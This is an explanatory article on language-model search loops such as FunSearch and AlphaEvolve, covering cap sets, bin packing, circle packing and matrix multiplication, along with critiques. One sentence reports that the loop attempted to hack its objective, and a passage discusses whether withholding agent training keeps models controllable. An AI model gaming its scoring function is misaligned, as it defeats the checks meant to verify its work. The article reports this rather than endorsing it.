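# Search and evolution loops around language models in automated scientific discovery

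## What is a generate-evaluate-select loop?

A generate-evaluate-select loop is a program that repeatedly asks a language model for candidate solutions to a problem, scores each one, and uses the best to prompt the next round. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including computer code, in reply to a text prompt. Since 2023, researchers have used these loops to search for mathematical constructions, faster algorithms and laboratory hypotheses, and to write whole research papers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, was the first major demonstration. The company followed it with AlphaEvolve in 2025, and many open-source programs now imitate both.

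When a loop finds something new, the credit could belong to the model, the search procedure around it, or the people who wrote the scoring program. Dividing the credit requires knowing what each part does.

### The parts

The model writes the candidates. In many loops a candidate is a program, and the model returns only a short edit that replaces some lines of an existing program. The prompt is everything the model receives before it writes. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve's prompt contains a task description, one or more earlier programs, their scores, and rules for formatting the edit.

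The evaluator scores each candidate. It can be a program, a proof checker, a laboratory experiment, another model or a person. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user must supply a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. The system cannot modify this function.

A memory, usually a database, stores past candidates with their scores. A selection rule then picks which of them go into the next prompt. Most systems leave some of this choice to chance rather than always taking the top scorer. *Escher-Loop* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) draws candidates at random with odds that depend on their rank, and one setting controls how strongly the draw favours the leaders. A stopping rule ends the loop when it reaches a target score or uses up a budget. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a run that continues until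 a candidate meets the performance target. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of its runs 100 iterations.

Novikov and colleagues write out the whole cycle in six lines of code:

1. Draw a parent program, and a few others for inspiration, from the database.
2. Build a prompt from them.
3. Ask the model for an edit.
4. Apply the edit to the parent.
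5. Run the evaluator on the result.
6. Store the new program with its score.

The loop usually repeats hundreds to thousands of times, according to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026). The code that runs the loop around the model is called the scaffold. Google now sells access to AlphaEvolve's scaffold as a service. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the models, the database and the prompt builder as Google's part. The customer is responsible for the evaluator.

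### One round, with circles

A standard test problem is to place a fixed number of non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The evaluator is easy to write. A circle with centre (x, y) and radius r lies inside the square if x and y are both between r and 1 − r. Two circles do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. The score is the sum of all the radii, or 0 if any check fails.

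With five circles, the starting program might place them in a row, each with radius 0.1, and score 0.5. The first prompt contains this program, its score and a request to improve it, and the model returns two edits (the edits are invented, but the geometry is real). One puts a circle of radius 0.25 in each corner and one of radius 0.15 in the middle. The radii add up to 1.15, but the middle circle's centre is only 0.354 from each corner circle's centre, less than their combined radii of 0.40, so the circles overlap and the score is 0. The other edit uses five circles of radius 0.2, four in the corners and one in the middle, which fit and score 1.0.

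The selection rule now makes the second layout the parent. In the next round, an edit that increases the radius of the corner circles to 0.25 and reduces that of the middle one to 0.1 scores 1.1. A further edit sets the middle radius to the exact size of the gap, √2/4 − 1/4 ≈ 0.10355, which raises the total to 1.10355. This equals the best known value for five circles in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, a public table of records. One of the four edits was wrong, and it used only one evaluation.

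With 26 circles, the same task becomes a research problem. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.635, and by August 2026 Packomania listed 2.635983. Sharma's *OpenEvolve*, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, shows how the program changed over one run. The hand-written starting program put a large circle in the middle, with a ring of eight and a ring of sixteen around it. By generation 10 the program used a hexagonal cluster with tuned radii, and by generation 100 it used staggered rows. The final program replaced the position formulas with a standard numerical optimiser, which worked out the coordinates given the sum of radii as the objective and the no-overlap constraints.

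Whether a loop can make that last move depends on how people set up the problem. *SeaEvo* (2026) reproduces a prompt for the same 26 circles that, by contrast, tells the model to place each circle explicitly rather than use an iterative search. The prompt also includes the score to beat and several geometric hints, such as that dense regions often follow hexagonal patterns and that perfect symmetry may not be optimal. The search space is the set of candidates that a formulation allows, and in both cases people defined it and provided some hints before the first round.

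### Genetic programming, and what a language model changes

The loop is much older than language models. In genetic programming, a method that the computer scientist John Koza pioneered, a computer keeps a population of programs, scores them, and breeds new ones from those that score better. Mutation replaces a random piece of a program with another random piece. Crossover swaps pieces between two parents. People wrote these rules by hand. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolution through Large Models* that the researcher often also had to choose which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which limited what it could produce.

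Code is hard to improve through random edits. Changing one random symbol in a program usually breaks it, whereas a small change to one number in a neural network usually shifts the output only a little. There are also far too many possible edits to try. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) describes the number of character-level edits as a combinatorial explosion. A 200-character program has about 19,000 possible single-character substitutions and about 10^19 ways to substitute five characters at once.

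Lehman and colleagues measured what a language model adds to the loop. They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and planted up to five bugs in it: four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor. A mutation had to repair every bug in a single edit. The success rate of conventional random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and with all five it never succeeded in 100,000 trials. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even at the time, could fix all five at once after training on edits programmers had made to real code.

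The model therefore serves as a better mutation rule. Its edits resemble changes a programmer would make, more of the edited programs run, and one edit can contain several changes that only work together. Nobody has to list the permitted mutations in advance. Lehman and colleagues ran their model inside an otherwise ordinary evolutionary algorithm. This kind of loop, called evolutionary search, keeps a population of scored candidates and has the model vary or combine the better ones.

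### Why selection matters

The natural thing to compare it with is repeated sampling: ask the model the same question many times, carry nothing over between tries, and keep the best answer. If each try succeeds independently with chance p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 22 succeeds 90% of the time. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a model software-repair tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It solved 15.9% of them with one sample each and 56% with 250. If every task had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved per sample, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them. The chances must therefore vary enormously from task to task, and for nearly half the tasks they were too small for 250 samples to find a solution.

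One reason p can be tiny is that a result may need several steps to go right. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that algorithm discovery rarely happens in one step. Suppose a result needs five steps, and the model gets each right with probability 0.1. The chance of getting all five right in a single attempt is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, so blind sampling needs about 100,000 attempts on average. If a loop can recognise a correct step and keep it, each step takes ten tries on average, and the whole result takes about 50.

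For k steps the comparison is 1/p^k against k/p. With five steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Full attempts, blind sampling | Single-step tries, keeping each correct step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 412 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

The units differ, since a blind attempt contains all five steps and a try in the loop contains one. The trend down the table still matters for dividing credit between the model and selection. Selection cuts the count by a factor of thousands when the model is usually wrong, but hardly at all when the model is usually right.

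Five steps is realistic. Pelleriti and colleagues traced the winning programs of 121 runs back to their starting points and found a median of six edits on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most of the budget went to branches that did not contribute to the winning program. Some chains are longer, and the program behind one of AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication results took 15 mutations.

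The figure of 50 holds only if the evaluator rewards partial progress. If the score stays at zero until all five steps are in place, a candidate with four correct steps scores the same as one with none. The loop then has no basis for selection, and the figure goes back to 100,000. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They found that it excelled where a smooth score allowed gradual improvement and sometimes struggled elsewhere.

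A score can also favor partial solutions that lead to worse final ones. Suppose the five-circle search had added one circle at a time and kept only the best layout at each stage. The best known layout for four circles totals 1.0068, with two circles of radius 0.293 on one diagonal and two of radius 0.211 in the other corners. The largest fifth circle that fits has a radius of about 0.062, for a total of 1.068. The five-circle record of 1.104 instead adds a circle to four equal ones, which total only 1.000, so this search would have discarded them. For this reason, AlphaEvolve's database is designed to preserve variety as well as high scores.

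### Reasoning skill, agent training and research autonomy

So far, the model has answered one question at a time. According to a University of Virginia lecture on coding agents, the model in AlphaEvolve only reads a prompt and writes an edit. It cannot test the edit before submitting it, look something up, or try again after a failure. This role requires reasoning skill, meaning the ability to give a good answer to a question that someone else has posed.

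Agent training teaches a model to carry out long tasks with tools, for example by running code, reading the error message, and changing the plan. It usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outcomes. A model can reason very well with little or no agent training.

Research autonomy is the ability to do research without people, and it has at least five components:

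1. choosing the problem
2. setting the measure of progress
3. persisting through failed attempts
4. noticing errors
5. deciding when to stop

In the circle-packing loop, none of these comes from the model. A person picked the problem and wrote the scoring function. Persistence comes from a few lines of code that start another round even if the last one went badly. The overlap check finds the errors, and the run ends when it reaches a preset target or budget. The model may well be capable of some of these things, but the loop doesn't require them, so a new packing record isn't evidence that the model has or lacks these abilities.

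Circle packing also makes the measure look easier to write than it usually is. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, compares the process to ordinary experimental science, where many details of an experiment only become clear once the first results are in, so the measure often needs rewriting along the way. Sakana AI's announcement of *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source loop, lists a system that generates its own problems as a future extension, so people still had to supply the problem.

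The distinction matters beyond mathematics because some AI safety researchers propose building models that reason well but withholding the training that would make them act, hoping that a system that only answers questions is easier to control. Loops test whether reasoning and acting can be separated this way. Withholding agent training adds little safety if a short program can turn a skilled question-answerer into a working researcher, but it adds much more if the autonomy still has to come from people and the evaluators they write.

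## How did FunSearch get new mathematics from a model that was usually wrong?

FunSearch set the pattern for later loops. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to beat records on the cap set problem in combinatorics, which the mathematician Terence Tao once described as perhaps his favourite open question.

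FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The team chose it for speed over quality and did not train it further on their problems. Codey had no agent training either. It continued unfinished code without running anything, receiving a numerical score or retaining any memory of earlier attempts. Most of its output was useless, but FunSearch was designed to work despite this.

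### The cap set problem

In a three-by-three grid with rows and columns numbered 0, 1 and 2, each point has two coordinates. Three different points form a line if their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too. Every row, column and diagonal is a line. The points (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) also form a line, which runs off one edge of the grid and comes back on the opposite one. The grid has 12 lines.

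A cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line. In two dimensions, the largest cap sets have four points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding any fifth point to these four would complete a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1).

The same rule works with more coordinates. The maximum is 9 points in three dimensions and 20 in four, but mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. An eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points and about 3^1,600 possible combinations, far too many to check.

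Mathematicians also want to know how fast the maximum grows with the dimension n. It is roughly C^n, where C is a constant called the capacity. The 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 form a cap set, so C is at least 2. There are only 3^n points, so C is at most 3. In 2017 Jordan Ellenberg, later a co-author of the FunSearch paper, and Dion Gijswijt lowered the upper bound to 2.756. The lower bound had risen only from 2.217 to 2.2180 in about twenty years.

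### A short function inside a fixed program

FunSearch never asks the model for a cap set. The researchers wrote a complete program, the skeleton, and left one function in it open. The skeleton builds a cap set greedily:

1. Give every point a priority, using the open function.
2. Add the available point with the highest priority.
3. Strike out every point that would complete a line with two points in the set.
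4. Return to step 2 until no points are left.

The open function takes a point and returns a number. Its first version returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking points in numerical order. The skeleton therefore collects exactly the points without a 2, which gives 256 points in eight dimensions, while the record was 496.

Step 3 guarantees a valid cap set whatever the priorities are, so a function built on a bad idea gives a small set, never a false result. Sizes also vary in small steps, so selection can favor functions that are only slightly better. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, call problems like this "hard-soft" because the function can be imprecise while the strict program around it enforces validity. The function can also be far shorter than the set it builds. A few lines of code generate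 one of FunSearch's later constructions, which contains 237,984 vectors.

The guarantee covers only what people thought to put in the skeleton and the evaluator. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Alexander Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, describes the loop's attempts to hack its objective.

### The loop

Each prompt contains two earlier functions. FunSearch sorts them by score, names the weaker one priority_v0 and the stronger one priority_v1, and adds the header of an empty priority_v2. The model then writes the body of priority_v2, continuing a series ordered from worse to better.

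FunSearch takes four samples from each prompt. An evaluator runs each new function inside the skeleton, and for cap sets it limits each run to 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards functions that crash, exceed the limits or produce invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores. The team typically ran 15 copies of the model and about 150 evaluators in parallel.

FunSearch splits the stored functions among ten separate populations, called islands. It takes both functions in a prompt from the same island and adds the new function to that island. Every four hours, it empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen remaining island. A population that stops improving therefore wastes a few hours, while the others continue.

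Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that score the same on every test input. It picks a group with score s with probability proportional to

e^(s/T)

where T starts at 0.1, falls towards 0 as the island gains programs, and resets after every 30,000. If the only test is the eight-dimensional cap set, a group whose sets are one point larger is at least e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked. Selection inside an island is almost purely greedy, so much of the variety has to come from keeping the islands apart. Within the chosen group FunSearch favours shorter functions, which keeps the code concise.

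### New cap sets

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large, according to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. At that rate, about 80 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

The researchers then worked out by hand what the winning function did. It compares coordinates in mirrored positions, which helped them describe the set as four blocks of 128 vectors. The construction resembles the Hill cap, the best possible set in six dimensions.

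The new 512-point set did not improve the known lower bound on the capacity C, which was 2.2180. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimensions, so copies of the 512-point set show only that C is at least 512^(1/8), or 2.181. To improve the bound, the team searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found one in 12 dimensions that raised the bound to 2.2184. A conventional constraint solver failed to find a set of this kind, even with 1,024 copies running for at least 50 hours each and constraints handcrafted by a mathematician.

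Most of the improvement came after researchers read the model's code and noticed a symmetry. The function treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. Three of the five runs found a full-size set, and all three found a symmetric one, even though fewer than 1% of full-size 12-dimensional admissible sets have this symmetry. The team rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202 in 24 dimensions. Of the total gain of 0.0022, 0.0004 came before this change and 0.0018 after it.

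### Bin packing

The team also applied FunSearch to a practical problem, online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. First fit, a standard rule, takes the first bin with enough room. Best fit takes the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that ranks the bins.

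The results below, from Romera-Paredes and colleagues, show the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum. The first two columns come from a standard benchmark, and the last two use item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

| Rule | 120 items | 1,000 items | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
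| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

FunSearch's rule avoids leaving gaps that no item can fill. In the benchmark, bins hold 150 units and items measure 20 to 100. Suppose an item of 60 arrives when one bin has 78 units left and another has 95. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves 18 units, too few for any later item. FunSearch's rule uses the second and leaves 35.

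Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, doubt that this counts as a discovery. They reduced the idea to a rule with two thresholds, which uses a bin if the fit is very tight and otherwise only if plenty of room would remain. Tuning the thresholds took minutes on a laptop, and the resulting rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's on the benchmark's distribution. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so first fit and best fit were weak baselines. They concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find theirs.

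They also dispute that FunSearch's programs are easy to interpret. The Weibull function subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score, and they had to run experiments to learn what this did. Readable code led to the symmetry in the cap set work, but evidently it isn't always easy to understand. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) adds that a later loop, Evolution of Heuristics, beat FunSearch on Weibull problems with a fraction of the computation.

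### What each part contributed

The supplement includes ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. Each version of FunSearch had five runs to find a symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions with the full 3,003 vectors.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
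| No evolution, same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutations instead of a model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to reliably tell 2 successes from 0. If two successes fell at random among ten runs, both would land in the first five 22% of the time. The average size of the sets is better evidence, and removing the skeleton or the evolution reduced it most. The version without evolution is repeated sampling, so this was an early sign that selection improved the results.

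Changing the model mattered less. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, never found the full set, but its sets were still large enough to beat the old bound on the capacity. Random mutations, used in place of a model, did much worse. The researchers designed the mutations by hand and tuned them knowing what FunSearch's best programs looked like, but every run fell at least 240 vectors short of the full set, even after 50 million programs. The team was still surprised at how well the skeleton and selection did without any model.

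The computer scientist Ernest Davis obtained figures for FunSearch's best run on this problem and reported them in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). The starting function was 1,161 vectors short. The gap fell to 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548, and zero after 1,732,100. Each improvement adds at least one vector, so at most 1,161 calls, fewer than one in a thousand, can have raised the best score. Random mutation needed over a million programs to come within 800 vectors, so although Codey was nearly always wrong, it was wrong much less often than random mutation. The team put the price of a two-million-sample run at $800 to $1,400.

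### Davis's critique and the later record

Davis thought the excitement over FunSearch was unwarranted. He saw no clear case that its mathematics was better than earlier contributions from AI. He also noted that Tao's favourite question was mainly whether cap sets can fill a constant share of the space, and the 2017 upper bound had already settled that.

Later work mostly supports him on the mathematics. *X-evolve* (2025), another search with a language model, raised the bound slightly, to 2.2203. An editors' note on *New lower bounds for cap sets*, the paper behind the old 2.2180 record, had suggested looking for something more general, a construction that takes any cap set and does slightly better than plain products of it. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) found one, which proved that no single cap set is the best in the long run. *A Constructive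 Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) has since raised the bound to 2.2292, a gain over FunSearch about four times as large as FunSearch's own gain over the 2.2180 record.

Davis was also surprised that the skeleton was the simplest possible greedy algorithm, and suspected that a cleverer one would do better. The FunSearch team tried the obvious improvement, letting the function see which points are already in the set, and gained nothing. Ellenberg and colleagues got worse results from it on another problem. Davis is right, though, that the method depends on its skeleton. Omar Fawzi, a FunSearch co-author, calls choosing a good one crucial in his slides *FunSearch* (2026).

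FunSearch has spread to other problems, despite the prediction that it would remain a niche technique. DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), now includes an update on its use in programming contests. People write the backbone of a solution, the model evolves the function that guides it, and the results beat those of top-percentile competitors. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reproduced the bin packing gain over best fit with independent code, then applied the method to Kalman filters, which estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Omar Fawzi is using the approach to find shorter proofs that a polynomial never falls below a given value.

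Davis had also asked how many problems the team tried without success, which the paper does not report. The reimplementation by Ellenberg and colleagues gives a partial answer, because it includes the failures. They tested seven models on three problems, with eight runs per model at $0.50 to $20 a run. None of the runs matched a record:

| Problem | Best result | Best known |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set in eight dimensions | 448 | 512 |
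| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 96 | 110 |
| Tightly spaced patterns that primes could follow | 582 | 672 |

These budgets were tiny compared with DeepMind's, but longer runs didn't obviously help. A single $25 cap set run with Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 370, while the best of eight short runs, which cost $4 in total, reached 379. In the grid experiments, the evolved functions favoured points near the edge, an idea that had not occurred to the researchers but made sense in hindsight.

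Davis's most interesting objection is that FunSearch's success reveals nothing about the model's mathematical ability, because nobody tells the model what problem it is working on. The cap set prompt does name the problem, in comments kept from the skeleton, but it leaves out the greedy algorithm and the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues themselves believe that the model makes little use of such context. The reimplementation is consistent with this, since on cap sets a model costing $0.50 a run averaged 390 points and GPT-4o, at $20 a run, averaged 388. Davis argued that if an AI with superhuman mathematical ability replaced Codey, FunSearch would give it no chance to use that ability. AlphaEvolve gives its model a fuller description of the task and much more of the program to change.

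## How does AlphaEvolve work, and what has it found?

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It runs the same kind of loop as FunSearch, but with newer models and far fewer restrictions on what they can read and change. DeepMind has used it on open mathematical problems and on Google's data centres and chips. Since July 2026, Google Cloud customers have been able to run it on their own code.

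### What the user supplies

The user writes an evaluator and a starting program. If the goal is to find a large graph with some property, the evaluator runs each candidate program to generate a graph, checks the property and returns the graph's size. Other evaluators train a neural network or run a long simulation. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate feasible.

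The starting program has to run, but it can be crude, with functions that just return a constant. The user puts a comment line before and after each block of code that the model may change. Everything outside these blocks stays fixed and connects them to the evaluator, much like FunSearch's skeleton. A program can have several blocks, so one reply from the model can change both a neural network's design and how it is trained.

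The user also decides what kind of program to evolve. The program can build the answer directly, as FunSearch's cap set functions did, or search for it within a time limit. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits highly symmetric answers, which short code can describe, and that search suits irregular ones.

### From prompt to database

Besides earlier programs and their scores, the prompt can include background from the user, such as equations, code or whole research papers. To vary the prompts, AlphaEvolve can choose at random among wordings that the user has written. It can also have the model write instructions for future prompts, and it evolves these instructions in a separate database.

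The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve sent its prompts to two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and produced many candidates, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

The model replies with search-and-replace edits. Each edit copies the lines to be changed exactly and gives the new lines below them. AlphaEvolve finds the old lines in the program and swaps in the new ones. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier. The model writes that the network is too small, replaces its three blocks of layers with six, and in a separate edit switches to an optimiser that discourages large weights. If the code is very short, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.

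AlphaEvolve can save a lot of computing by testing programs in stages. Each new program starts with a small, easy test and moves on to harder ones only if it does well. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that tracking several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They think this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to contain different ideas, all of which are shown to the model.

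To preserve variety, the database combines FunSearch's islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an older evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates into a grid by their features and keeps the best one in each cell. A candidate can then survive as the best of its type even if candidates of another type score higher. In the five-circle example, a grid that separated equal radii from unequal ones would have kept the layout of four equal circles, which scores slightly lower than the other layout but leads to the record.

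Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model can change | One Python function of 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate one | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier functions | Earlier programs, feedback, instructions and background |
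| Scores | One | One or more |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |

AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluators because it needs only thousands of candidates. At 100 hours of computing each, a million candidates would take 100 million hours. The last row is relevant to Davis's complaint that FunSearch gave a more capable model no chance to use its ability. AlphaEvolve does give it that chance, and in DeepMind's ablations a small model on its own did worse than the full system.

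### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. To get one entry of the product of matrices A and B, the usual method takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds the results. Two 2×2 matrices need eight multiplications this way. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, because it multiplies sums of entries and lets the unwanted terms cancel. Two of Strassen's seven products are

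p = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)

q = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

The sum of p and q is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top right entry of the answer. The method saves a multiplication because it reuses p and q in other entries.

A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again for each product of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. Repeating this for larger matrices reduces the work of multiplying two n × n matrices from about n³ operations to about n^2.807. A 48-multiplication method would lower the exponent to 2.7925. Extra additions affect only the constant factor.

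Finding such a method means finding what mathematicians call a tensor decomposition. The method computes a list of products, each a weighted sum of A's entries times a weighted sum of B's entries. It then adds each product, with further weights, to the entries of the answer. In the 4×4 case each matrix has 16 entries, so three lists of 16 weights describe each product and its contribution to the answer.

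The correct answer also fits in a table. Take any entry of A, any entry of B and any entry of the answer, and write 1 if the product of the first two belongs in the third, or 0 if it doesn't. This gives a 16 × 16 × 16 table, or tensor, with 64 ones and 4,032 zeros. Each product in the method contributes a simple table of its own, in which every number is one weight from each list multiplied together. A method with 48 multiplications is therefore a set of 48 simple tables that add up to the correct one:

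u₁(a)v₁(b)w₁(c) + … + u₄₈(a)v₄₈(b)w₄₈(c) = T(a, b, c)

Here u, v and w are the lists of weights, T is the correct table, and the equation must hold for every choice of a, b and c. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives the general form of these conditions, which are called the Brent equations. For 48 products, there are 4,096 equations and 2,304 unknown weights.

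A computer can search for a solution numerically by starting with random weights, measuring how far the sum is from the correct table, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve's starting program did this with a standard optimiser. The language model proposed changes to the program but never proposed the weights themselves. The evaluator ran each program on a range of matrix sizes from many random starting points. It scored each program on the fewest multiplications the program achieved and the share of starting points that achieved them. The second measure rewards partial progress, since a program can improve its score by reaching 49 multiplications more reliably before it ever reaches 48.

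The evolved program added random noise to the weights, sometimes replaced weights with random values, and penalised very large ones. It also penalised weights that were far from a whole or half number, and increased this penalty as the run went on. Adding noise and penalising large weights are familiar techniques in machine learning. Georgiev and colleagues later concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at this kind of problem, where a result is within reach of current mathematics but nobody has found it because the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time and effort to find.

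Numerical search leaves small errors, and a method that is almost correct would give wrong answers. The evaluator therefore rounded every weight to the nearest whole or half number so that the equations could be checked exactly. The prompt included an instruction to write programs that produce nearly whole weights, and the new penalty also favored such weights.

### Was 48 a record?

Novikov and colleagues call the result the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had already reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed for ordinary numbers, but they don't work on blocks, so they can't speed up the multiplication of larger matrices.

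Even in its own setting, though, AlphaEvolve was probably not first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result. Kaporin's paper came out in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve, and used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method. The two algorithms are different, since Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's has no equivalent without complex numbers, while AlphaEvolve's does.

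AlphaEvolve's original version also needed complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Multiplying two of them normally takes three or four ordinary multiplications, so the method offered little for ordinary matrices. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers about a month after the announcement. If U, V and W are invertible matrices, then

(U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) = U⁻¹(AB)W

so anyone can transform the inputs this way, multiply them, and transform the answer back. The transformations can be absorbed into the weights, which gives a new method with the same number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues used symmetries in AlphaEvolve's solution to find U, V and W that turn every weight into an ordinary fraction. Their version works in any number system that allows division by two. Moran and colleagues later proved that no transformation of this kind can make all the weights whole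 numbers.

*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among methods that work on blocks, 48 is still the lowest known number of multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices outside arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The paper keeps the 48 multiplications but cuts the additions and other simple operations from 315 to 204. Multiplying large n × n matrices now takes about 7.375 × n^2.7925 operations, compared with 6 × n^2.8074 for a standard form of Strassen's method. The gain is mostly theoretical so far, because on these figures the new method does less arithmetic only when the matrices have more than about a million rows. More elaborate versions of both methods lower that threshold to several thousand rows, not counting the operations needed to convert the matrices.

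AlphaEvolve also lowered the best known count of multiplications for 13 other matrix sizes. For a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 matrix, it reduced the count from 66 to 63. Specialised searches remain competitive. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, 2025) improved the count for about thirty sizes without a language model. The flip graph method makes small changes that turn one correct algorithm into another, looking for one with fewer multiplications. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) matched the best known count for 32 sizes using only −1, 0 and 1 as weights. Algorithms with these weights run faster on real hardware than those with fractions or complex numbers.

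### The wider mathematical record

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched constructions are probably already the best possible, so 20% may understate how well it did. On the other hand, most of the improvements were small:

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
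|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a hexagon that holds a set of smaller hexagons (less is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, in number theory (less is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |
| Upper bound in an autocorrelation problem, on how evenly a function can overlap with itself (less is better) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 |

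In most of these searches, each new program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a search through millions of constructions, each of which took little compute. Programs that made large changes tended to do best early on, while those that made fine adjustments did best later. The final construction may come from a chain of different programs, which makes the search hard to interpret.

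Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, expanded the list to 67 problems and reported the failures too. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most problems and improved several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours, though adding expert advice to the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They concede that conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements, but only with more expert attention to each problem.

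They also compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much to read text and a thirtieth as much to write it. On the autocorrelation problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost far less overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Using both models sometimes worked better than using the strong model alone, perhaps because the weaker model added different ideas.

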